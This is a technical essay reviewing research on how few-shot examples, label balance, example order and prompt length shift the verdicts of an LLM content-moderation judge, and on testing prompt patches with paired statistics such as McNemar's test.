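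3. The judge works through the hard cases again, writes feedback on its own judgements, and revises its standing instructions after every four cases.

The process uses no human labels. The researchers used them only to measure the result, on 1,247 cases from one benchmark and 1,000 from another. They report how often the judge was right in both orders and how often its two choices agreed. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives how often it was wrong both times.

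| Result over the two orders | VL-RewardBench, before → after | Multimodal RewardBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.9% → 64.8% | 74.7% → 80.8% |
| Choice depends on the order | 19.9% → 6.0% | 13.7% → 5.3% |
| Wrong both times | 27.2% → 29.2% | 11.6% → 13.9% |

The method settled most of the wavering cases and got far more of them right than wrong. But it couldn't reduce the number of cases in the last row, because it never counts a case as hard if the judge gets it wrong in both orders. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. These cases are like the veiled threats in Dasgupta's example, and finding them takes human labels.

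Revising the instructions only on hard cases worked better than revising them on every case. With every case, the judge processed nearly three times as much text. It did equally well on the first benchmark, but on the second it was right both times in only 72.7% of cases, fewer than with no revision. Because the judge was rewriting instructions rather than collecting examples, the experiment is evidence about which cases are worth learning from, but not about how to use them to correct the judge. A judge that allows or blocks single messages also has no order to swap, so its operator would have to look for verdicts that change on a rerun.

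### Three ways to patch one over-block

Suppose the judge has blocked "this heat is going to kill me" on every run, and two reviewers agree that the policy allows it. The operator could add any of the following to the prompt.

| Patch | Examples added |
|---|---|
| The mistake alone | "this heat is going to kill me": allow |
| The mistake and a near-identical message to block | the same, plus "this knife is going to kill you": block |
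| A typical case of the same kind | "this homework is killing me": allow |

Gao's results give some support to adding the mistake, though in that work the examples changed with every input. On its own, the mistake fits more than one rule, so the judge might learn that exaggerated complaints are harmless, or that messages containing "kill" are harmless.

The contrasting message rules out the second reading because it also contains "kill" but its correct verdict is "block". Pairs also keep the labels balanced, whereas mistakes drawn at random would nearly all be labeled "allow". In a related approach, *MarginSel* (2025) has the model list every label that might fit the input, then picks examples for which the model gave the same list, whatever their correct labels. For a judge, these would be messages for which it listed both "allow" and "block", and their correct verdicts would include both.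 These messages needn't closely resemble each other, so *MarginSel* doesn't test near-identical pairs. The argument for pairs is good, but it still rests mainly on reasoning rather than experiments.

The Bluesky results support using typical cases, at least for avoiding false alarms. But the typical cases there were mostly violations, and the operator here wants to teach an exception. The judge may already allow "this homework is killing me", in which case the example might change nothing. A typical case is more promising if the operator picks it from the judge's mistakes. If 40 of the 294 over-blocks are complaints about heat, hunger or homework, the one closest to the middle of that group probably represents the rest better than the first one somebody noticed.

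The most defensible choice is therefore to group the confirmed mistakes, take a typical one from each large group, and pair it with a similar message that has the opposite verdict. Instead of inventing the second message, the operator can take it from the 170 harmful messages that the judge rightly blocked if the mistake is an over-block, or from the 9,506 harmless messages that it rightly allowed if the mistake is an under-block. Real messages are also likely to make better contrasts than the knife message, which is so plainly a threat that it does little to show where the line between harmful and harmless lies.

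## How an added example changes verdicts on other inputs

Suppose the operator adds "this heat is going to kill me" to the prompt with the verdict "allow". The judge may become more likely to allow similar exaggerations, as intended. It may also become slightly more likely to allow everything, including threats, because the prompt now contains one more "allow". Either change corrects the verdict on the added message, so retesting that message doesn't show which change occurred.

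### A content term and a bias term

A judge that answers in one word gives "block" one probability and "allow" another. The logarithm of their ratio, called the log-odds, is positive when "block" is the likelier answer. A simple model splits it into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{block})}{p(\text{allow})} = s(x) + b$$

The content term $s(x)$ depends on the message $x$, while the bias term $b$ depends only on the prompt. The judge blocks when $s(x) > -b$, so changing $b$ shifts the threshold for every message. *Beyond Performance* (2024) defines label bias similarly, as a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the input.

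Ideally, an "allow" example lowers $s(x)$ for messages like it and changes nothing else. If it also lowers $b$, it can flip the verdict on any message near the threshold. Take a veiled threat, "I know where your kids go to school", with $s(x) = 0.5$. With $b = 0$, the judge gives "block" a probability of 62% and blocks it. If each "allow" example lowered $b$ by 0.05, twelve of them would bring the sum to −0.1 and the probability to 48%. The judge would then let the threat through, although none of the twelve examples resembled it. (These numbers are invented, and the effects of real examples needn't add up so neatly.)

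### How much the verdict in an example teaches

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave some reason to doubt that examples changed the content term at all. Min, Lyu and colleagues put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced their correct labels with random ones. They tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring the answers, on as many as 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Examples seemed to help mainly by identifying a task that the models already knew. If that were all they did, a patch would teach the judge almost nothing about complaints of heat.

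Later work found that results varied widely around the average. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a gap of about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels on a hate speech dataset, using GPT-J, one of the models Min and colleagues had tested. Across 17 datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Margatina and colleagues found that random labels also clearly hurt performance on almost every dataset when the examples closely resembled the input, as a patch does when the message being judged is similar to it.

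Model size mattered too. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt. This mostly didn't affect small models' answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 largely followed the reversed labels, and its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. But Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had extra training in following instructions, never fell below chance and seemed to rely more on what the labels normally mean. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) concludes that models use the labels of examples, but that examples can't fully overcome preferences acquired in pre-training.

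A patch is meant to cause this kind of change, since it contradicts the verdict the judge would have given. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of people trying to make such changes. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, each labeled 100 YouTube comments from videos about gun control as "keep" or "remove". They then had 15 minutes to write a filter for GPT-4 in plain language, with examples if they wished. On average, the filters reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, and precision hardly improved after the first two.

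When participants couldn't describe what they wanted, many pasted in representative comments, including ones the filter had got wrong. The filter sometimes still misjudged the pasted comment itself. One participant copied in an unwanted comment and complained that "it still wouldn't remove it". Another said that many very similar examples confused the model, and a third struggled to make it distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" or "kill". These reports come from interviews, and Wang and colleagues didn't count how often a pasted example failed. The model dates from 2023 and judged comments in batches of ten, which may have made failures more likely. In the formula, an example can push $s(x)$ in the right direction but not far enough to cross the threshold.

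### How label balance moves the threshold

An added example can bias a model towards that example's label. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and had it classify new ones, half of them positive. When one label was more common among the examples, a small version of GPT-3 heavily favoured that label, an effect they called majority label bias. The order of the examples also affected the results. On some tasks, GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, because it kept repeating that example's label.

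With one prompt, GPT-3 labeled far too many negative reviews positive. It would have been right 94% of the time if it had answered "positive" only when the probability of that answer was above 0.68, instead of the usual 0.5. The model could tell the two kinds of review apart, but the prompt had made its probabilities for "positive" too high.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data:

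1. Replace the input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label.
2. Divide the label probabilities for every real input by those recorded for "N/A".
3. Choose the label with the larger result.

With one prompt of two examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. After the division, it labels a review positive only if

$$\frac{p}{0.618} > \frac{1-p}{0.382}, \quad\text{that is, } p > 0.618.$$

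The method assumes that "N/A" has a content term of zero, so its log-odds, $\log(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.48$, come entirely from bias. Dividing by these probabilities subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of every review. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made almost no difference on film reviews with eight examples, where accuracy was already 95.6%.

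Calibration works less well when every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat". The models recognized at most 12% of dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. Calibration left a gap of 40 points on this task.

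An operator who adds examples only from successful appeals creates the same kind of prompt, with every example labeled "allow". But Liu's six models had no instruction training, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. In one instruction-tuned model, putting the examples in the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points, while a second model behaved unpredictably. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also found less majority label bias in larger and instruction-tuned models. A current frontier model with a written policy would probably shift less, but these experiments don't show how much less.

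### A judge with skewed examples

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary classification, but *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested an LLM judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The judge checked another model's answers to questions about videos against reference answers and gave a verdict of "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject). The researchers changed the four examples in the judge's prompt while keeping the answers the same. Two people who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

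The error columns in the table below show how many bad answers the judge accepted and how many good ones it rejected, out of 200.

| "Yes" examples | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: errors | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 and 30 | 64.0% | 31 and 30 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 and 42 | 61.5% | 35 and 39 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 and 36 | 66.0% | 32 and 27 |
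| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 and 7 | 83.0% | 52 and 13 |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With three "yes" examples in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. Three "no" examples did not cause a corresponding drop in the rate.

The jump barely affects the total number of errors. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with three "yes" examples, and 82 and 69 with the two balanced sets. Someone tracking only accuracy would not have noticed that the judge had almost stopped rejecting good answers and was accepting about twice as many bad ones.

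Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so "yes" examples add to the bias while "no" examples must first cancel it. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this. Their table gives the explanation little support, since the judge with balanced examples accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases.

The experiment also used only one small judge on one kind of task, with a single set of examples at each skewed label balance. The same four examples produced the jump on both datasets, so some peculiarity of those examples could be responsible. That set also had a different mix of question types from the others. When the prompt held only one example, scores were 5 to 7 points higher with a "yes" example than with a "no" example, which fits the label-balance explanation. But those scores come from the full test sets, where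 the examples may also have changed the answers being judged.

Lenient examples may not be the only ones that shift verdicts. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images made positive diagnoses more often as the share of positive examples rose, and the increase was almost linear. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 also flagged many more posts after 90 unsafe and ten safe examples replaced the written policy, though losing the policy may explain part of the increase. It is also unclear whether a judge that leans towards "yes" is leaning towards approval or towards the word itself. "Allow" examples are the risky ones if it leans towards approval, but if it leans towards the word and the prompt asks whether a message breaks the policy, the risk comes from examples marked as violations.

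When most of a judge's examples have the same verdict, the judge may give that verdict too often. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge steps in a chain of reasoning, using 128 to 1,024 past examples, of which 66% to 95% were correct steps. On three of the five tasks, Llama-3.1-8B accepted every step. On an object-tracking task, Qwen3.5-27B caught only 42 of 104 wrong steps, yet its accuracy was 85% because most steps were correct. A separate statistical predictor, which used the same examples and Qwen's internal representation of each step, caught 93 of them, so the examples contained information that the prompted model hadn't used.

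Mo and colleagues didn't try balanced examples, so they can't say how much of this the imbalance caused. Label balance is evidently not the only thing that moves the threshold, because Qwen3.5-9B rejected every step on a word-sorting task even though 82% of its examples were correct ones.

### Fewer mistakes and more missed threats

In the running example, the correct label would be "allow" for 91% of mistakes drawn at random, a stronger skew than the 75% that Ahmad and colleagues tested. To illustrate how such patches could affect the usual measures, suppose that a batch of them lowers over-blocking from 3% to 2% of harmless messages and detection from 85% to 75% of harmful ones.

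| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked | 294 | 196 |
| Harmful messages missed | 30 | 50 |
| Total errors | 324 | 246 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 37% | 43% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 86.5% |

After the patches, the judge makes almost a quarter fewer errors, and its accuracy and precision improve, but it lets through two thirds more harmful messages. Balanced accuracy, which Mo and colleagues used for their lopsided data, falls. It is the average of the share of harmful messages and the share of harmless messages that the judge classifies correctly, which were 85% and 97% before the patches.

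The added examples spare 98 harmless messages but let through 20 more harmful ones, so they are worth using if missing a harmful message is less than about five times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That might be true on a joke forum, but hardly for a judge that checks an AI agent's commands. Either way, the operator has changed how strict the policy is without noticing. If the examples only moved the threshold, the operator could have got the same result by adjusting it directly, and could have undone the change just as easily.

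### Keeping the threshold in place

Balancing the labels is the simplest precaution. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the judge stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus with both balanced sets. An operator with 18 "allow" patches and two "block" patches would need 16 more "block" examples to balance them. Pairing each mistake with a contrasting message also balances the labels, and the contrast helps with the content term.

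An even split of labels doesn't guarantee a bias term of zero, because the order of the examples and the model's existing biases also contribute. Matching the label proportions in real traffic would be worse, since 98% of the examples would then be labeled "allow". Balancing the examples also won't fix a poor judge. Ahmad and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa between 0.17 and 0.36 across all their conditions, including the balanced ones, while the kappa between the two human raters was about 0.69.

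Calibration targets the bias term directly, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend it, though they didn't test it. But the "N/A" version is a bad fit for moderation because it assumes that an empty input should score evenly on both labels. That is reasonable for film reviews, but an empty message breaks no policy, so a good judge should be nearly certain to allow it. If the judge gives "N/A" a 2% chance of "block", calibration lowers the threshold to 2%, and the judge will block any message it considers even slightly suspicious.

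*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes two later methods. One replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, and the other, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of inputs. For a moderation judge, it may be enough to run some neutral messages through the judge before and after a patch, and subtract only the shift in their average log-odds. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tried it. All such corrections require the probabilities of the verdict words. They are less useful for a judge that reasons at length first, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge writes it.

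Ahmad and colleagues also advise averaging results over at least four draws of examples. They drew five single examples at random and found that the share of NExT-QA answers the judge accepted ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, depending on the example. The best draw was 16 points above a prompt with no example, but the average gain was only 6 points, which could have been chance. With four examples in the prompt, the sets that weren't skewed towards "yes" differed by only about 4 points.

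Averaging results over several draws of examples shows whether a gain comes from adding examples in general or from one lucky choice, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the draws share. If 91% of the mistakes in the pool are labeled "allow", the average will be as lenient as the individual prompts, so the operator has to balance the labels before drawing examples.

The operator can find out which effect a batch of patches is having by comparing it with a placebo batch. The placebo has the same numbers of "allow" and "block" examples in the same order, but they come from unrelated messages that the judge already gets right. If over-blocking falls just as much with the placebo, the patches have mostly moved the threshold. If over-blocking falls further with the real patches, and the judge misses no more threats than with the placebo, the judge has probably learned something about the messages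 it used to get wrong.

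## How the order and number of examples change verdicts

The placebo batch has to match the order of the real patches because order alone can change a judge's verdicts. A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so its reading of each example depends on the examples before it. Nearly all the evidence on order effects comes from ordinary classification with general prompt examples, and none of the experiments in this section gave a judge its own mistakes as examples.

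### From GPT-3 to current models

In 2021 tests by Zhao and colleagues, a small GPT-3 model given four film reviews as examples scored anywhere from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending only on the order of the examples. Much of this variation came from recency bias, a tendency to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive.

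In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples, two per label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy varied less with larger models, but only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points when it had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones. An order that worked well with one model did not necessarily work well with another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the second largest.

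Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, which suggests they shifted the bias term. Calibration raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. Either its estimate of the shift was wrong, or the order also affected how well the model could tell the labels apart.

The effect is smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano, on topic sorting, exam questions and mathematics. The study drew ten sets of examples for each task and ran each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. Its accuracy varied by 6.1 points across orders when it sorted texts into 14 categories, but only 0.9 points when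 it matched news stories to locations.

Two points is small compared with the swings reported in 2021, but adding one example probably wouldn't gain much more than that. Some of the difference may also be noise from rerunning the model, which Li and colleagues didn't measure separately. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 LLM judges with reworded instructions and accounted for this noise by using each judge's agreement with itself on an identical prompt as a baseline. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks.

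A steady average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences from up to 12 examples. Some attention heads, which are small units within the models' attention layers, look up the labels of examples that match the input and give more weight to later examples. In one of the models, about two dozen other heads counteract the most recent label, and removing them biased the model towards whichever label came last.

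These two influences roughly cancel on average, so reordering the examples didn't change the model's mean log-odds for the right answer. But it moved the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. For a judge, a shift of 1 would turn a 50% probability of "block" into 73% or 27%. These models had no instruction training and mostly used made-up labels, so the size of the shift may not carry over. Even so, reordering could change a judge's verdicts on borderline messages while its error rates stay the same.

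### Early or late?

Current models sometimes give the earliest items in a prompt the most influence, whereas recency bias would favor the newest example. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 LLMs up to 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels fit most of the items. Accuracy was generally highest when the items with the majority label came first, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst orders. In 72% of the 222 reasoning traces studied that had led to wrong answers, the model mostly discussed items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200.

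This is weak evidence about judges, because counting labels is a different task from learning from examples. Still, it raises the possibility that a judge with a very long list of patches neglects the newest ones. An operator can test whether earlier or later examples influence a particular judge more by moving one "allow" example from the end of the list to the start and comparing how often the judge blocks.

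The position of the whole list also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five examples between four places in the prompts of ten open models. On average, the models did best with the examples at the very start of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. They generally did worst with the examples after the input. Larger models were less sensitive to position. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 but under 10% from the 70-billion one. The best place also varied by task. On news topics, for example, the larger Llama did best with the examples after the instructions. For a judge, either place in the system prompt seems reasonable, as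 long as the examples come before the message under review.

### Separating a patch's content from its position

Suppose the judge's prompt holds four "allow" examples and four "block" examples, and the last one is a "block". The operator appends "this heat is going to kill me" with the verdict "allow", and over-blocking falls. The cause may be the new example's content, the shift in label balance, or the example's position. If the judge has recency bias, ending the list with "allow" makes it more lenient about everything, and appending a "block" example later could undo that.

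Combining the placebo test with the design of Li and colleagues can separate these effects. The operator prepares three lists and runs each of them in ten random orders on the same labelled messages:

- the old examples alone
- the old examples plus the patch
- the old examples plus a placebo with the verdict "allow"

The spread within each list shows the effect of order plus any rerun noise. The difference between the first and third lists shows the effect of one more "allow", and that between the second and third shows what the patch's content adds. The operator should again compare over-blocking and under-blocking separately.

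Ten orders may sound excessive, but a single comparison is very unreliable. Suppose accuracy varies by a standard deviation of 2 points from one order to another, as it did on average in *Order Matters*, and the patch does nothing. If the operator runs one random order of the old list and one of the new, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$ points. The useless patch then appears to gain 1.5 points or more about 30% of the time. Averaging over ten orders of each list reduces that standard deviation to 0.9 points, and the same false gain appears only about 5% of the time. (Appending leaves the old examples in their places, so a real before-and-after comparison may be less noisy than two random orders. It also puts the new example in the one place where recency bias would help it most.)

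With 500 test messages, the three lists take 15,000 runs of the judge, about a day and a half of traffic in the running example. That is too many for every small correction but practical for a weekly batch. A check that requires fewer runs is to test the patched prompt three times, with the new example first, in the middle and last. If most of the gain disappears when the example isn't last, the gain probably came from the example's position rather than its content.

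### What happens as examples accumulate

A loop that only adds examples makes the prompt longer every round, and studies have found conflicting results on whether the extra examples help. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
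|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The first two models improved slightly, but with 200 articles the gains could be due to chance. Two of the Llama models did best with no examples, and the third did best with one or two but much worse with eight.

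Some of these scores may reflect how the answers were processed more than how well the models did. When the prompt had five examples, the program that first extracted the topics couldn't read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the model scored 0.26. With a better program, it scored 0.79. Dwivedi and Soni blame long answers that buried the topic in a sentence. But the first program, as printed, searches the whole answer for a topic name and would have found "World" in the sample answer they give. That sample is also longer than the 20-token limit they set on answers (a token is a word or part of one), so the cause is unclear. The better program can also misread answers, because it takes the first topic name it finds, even if the model mentions it only in passing.

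With fewer than four examples, at least one of the four topics has none, and Dwivedi and Soni always sorted the examples by topic. The drop at one to three examples could therefore be partly due to label balance and order rather than the number of examples.

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with up to 160 examples. They call the harm from too many examples over-prompting. The seven models they tested sorted software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as speed or security. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, the smallest Llama model got worse from the start, and Mistral 7B kept improving. The results also depended on the task. When the models had to choose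 among 12 categories, the two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples.

Results from many-shot prompting, which puts dozens to thousands of examples in the prompt, are more encouraging. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, prompts with hundreds of examples matched the performance of models trained on the task. Its own tests used up to 128 examples. On classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily as examples were added, and the differences between five random orders stayed small. Lu and colleagues had found that adding examples did not make GPT-2 less sensitive to their order.

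The results were different when the examples included worked reasoning. On mathematics and detective stories, models that answer directly often got worse with more examples. Models that reason before answering mostly improved, and Qwen3-14B went from 66% to 73% on geometry between 16 and 128 examples. For both kinds of model, the order mattered more as the list grew. Many judges have examples with written reasons, like the critiques in Honeycomb's prompt, so an operator shouldn't assume that a long list makes order harmless. (A reason for blocking a message is much simpler than a geometry proof, so the judge may also behave more like a plain classifier.)

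### Why the studies disagree

The number of possible answers probably explains part of the disagreement. One of the classification tasks that Chung and colleagues used has 77 labels, so a short prompt can't include an example of each, and a longer one keeps adding information. For a judge that only allows or blocks, two examples can show both verdicts. More examples can still help if the policy has many exceptions, because each exception works like a small category, but ten more examples of the same kind, such as jokes about the heat, would add almost nothing.

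Tang and colleagues gave each input the examples closest to it in wording, so the hundredth example was less similar to the input than the tenth. Their curves therefore combine the effect of a longer prompt with that of less relevant examples. A fixed list of patches has a related problem, because most of its examples are irrelevant to any given message from the start.

Models also differ in how well they use long prompts, and size only roughly predicts this, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B show. Neither study that found a decline tested a 2026 frontier model with a long list, so their turning points are poor guides to a current judge. Longer prompts can also change the format of the judge's answers. If a moderation system treats unreadable answers as "allow", a formatting problem will make the judge look more lenient. Operators can catch this by counting unreadable answers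 before and after each patch.

### Setting a limit and keeping to it

No experiment supports a single maximum number of examples for all judges. About 20 examples, or ten contrasting pairs, is a sensible starting limit, since several models in *The Few-shot Dilemma* did best with that many or fewer. The operator can run the judge with 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, trying each list in several random orders, and keep the shortest list that does about as well as the best one. The run with no examples is worth including because it might have scored best for two of the models in the table above.

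When the list is full, it is better to start by removing near-duplicates and examples that a clearer policy has made unnecessary. Removing the oldest example is simpler, but it may be the only one of its kind, and removing it can bring back the mistake it fixed. After the first cuts, the operator can test the list in several orders, leaving out one pair at a time, and remove the pair whose absence does the least harm overall. Removing whole pairs also keeps the labels balanced. A shorter list may be enough, since Chung and colleagues cite a study in which a subset of influential examples often produced the gains from long lists.

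The examples also need a rule for their order. Searching for the best order can work. Li and colleagues came within 2% of the best accuracy on classification tasks by trying 16 to 32 random orders, and about 250 labelled cases were enough to choose between them. But each patch changes the list and requires a new search, and good orders for one mathematics dataset were no better than average on another. Lu and colleagues proposed a search that needs no labelled cases. It prefers orders that make the model give each possible answer about equally often on a set of test inputs. On real forum traffic, this search would favour orders that make the judge block about half of all messages, so the test messages would have to be about half harmful.

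Most operators only need to shuffle the list once, keep that order, and insert each new pair at a random place instead of at the end. Shuffling the list for every message would avoid a constant bias, but the judge might then give different verdicts on identical messages. Taking a majority vote across several orders gives steadier verdicts but requires a separate judge call for each order, so it makes most sense for borderline messages.

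Every example also adds to the cost of every verdict. At 50 tokens each, 20 examples add 1,000 tokens to the prompt, or 10 million a day for 10,000 messages. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that costs $10 a day, and 200 examples would cost $100. Adding a 100-word reason to each example would more than triple either figure. Many providers charge less for the start of a prompt when it repeats from one call to the next, which is another reason to keep the examples in a fixed order and place them before the message. Longer prompts also take longer to process, and the delay may matter more than the money when the judge must approve a message before anyone sees it, or a command before an AI agent runs it.

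## Testing a patch before using it

A patch meant to correct one message can change the verdict on many others, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the new prompt. The operator has to run the old and new prompts on the same labelled messages and compare their verdicts case by case. Standard statistical methods for this comparison apply to any two versions of a judge. However, the experiments in this section mostly tested revised instructions or ordinary prompt examples, not judges patched with their own mistakes.

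### One patch, 400 messages

Suppose the operator has written ten pairs of examples to help the judge catch veiled threats. Each pair contains a threat that the judge missed and a similar harmless message. The test has four steps:

1. Collect messages that arrived after the operator chose the examples, and remove any close copies of those examples.
2. Have two reviewers label the messages without seeing either prompt's verdict.
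3. Run both prompts on every message, with the same model and settings.
4. Count the fixed cases (wrong before, right now) and the broken cases (right before, wrong now), separately for harmful and harmless messages.

Close copies can inflate the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) cites a study in which having the same tasks in the training and test data raised a detector's score by up to 25.8 points.

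In this example, the operator collects 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages, and the old prompt makes its usual mistakes.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with both prompts | 167 | 192 | 359 |
| Fixed | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Broken | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong with both prompts | 19 | 5 | 24 |

Accuracy rises from 91% to 92.75%. Under-blocking falls from 15% to 11% of harmful messages, but over-blocking rises from 3% to 3.5% of harmless ones, an increase you can't see from accuracy alone.

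### Could the gain be chance?

The 383 messages on which both prompts were right or both were wrong can't show which prompt is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 17 that changed. If the patch made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

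$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{17}{k}\frac{1}{2^{17}} = \frac{2\times 9{,}402}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14.$$

A patch with no net effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, a probability of about 0.14. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the data don't show whether the patch helped. A split of 13 to 4 would have given 0.049. Since a single message could have changed the formal conclusion, it would be unwise to treat the cut-off as a sharp line.

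Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) report in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is also too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, it raised a false alarm in only 2% of trials on average, when it should have done so in up to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the p-value. Here that probability is 0.047, so the p-value falls to about 0.10 and the conclusion stays the same.

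Some of the 17 changes may not come from the patch, because verdicts can change on a rerun. At the rates Weng and colleagues measured, reruns alone would change 3 to 27 verdicts in 400 messages. On fresh data, this noise doesn't bias the comparison towards either prompt, but it can hide a small gain. Running the old prompt twice shows how much noise to expect.

### How many messages would settle it

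Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of test cases. With $c$ for the share of verdicts that change between right and wrong, and $d$ for the gain in accuracy, it becomes

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(c-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% cut-off and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With $c = 17/400$ and $d = 0.0175$, the operator needs about 1,080 messages. If the true gain is only 1 point and the same share of verdicts changes, the operator needs about 3,300.

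Giving each prompt its own set of messages would take far more messages, about 3,800 per prompt, to detect the 1.75-point gain. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three document-classification prompts by running them all on the same documents. It could detect differences as small as about 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001 documents, and about 0.35 points with 38,377.

These numbers assume that the messages are independent. If a patch helps the judge recognize jokes about the heat, it may fix ten such jokes in one thread, which is much weaker evidence than ten fixes in ten threads. In one of Kotawala's comparisons of two models on exam questions, the required number rose from 432 to 13,621 after accounting for how their differences clustered by subject. Taking one message per thread avoids most of this problem. An operator who checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it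 is low enough also needs a stricter test, and this roughly doubled the required number in the same study.

### A gain measured on ten questions

Real tests of judges are often far smaller. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers of an AI research assistant at AstraZeneca. Five experts had scored the answers to 30 questions 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: completeness, relevance, clarity and scope. The researchers set aside 20 questions as possible prompt examples and held out the other ten for testing. With examples added, the judge's agreement with the experts on the held-out questions rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The final prompt kept eight examples, but the researchers hadn't selected them for being mistakes the judge had made.

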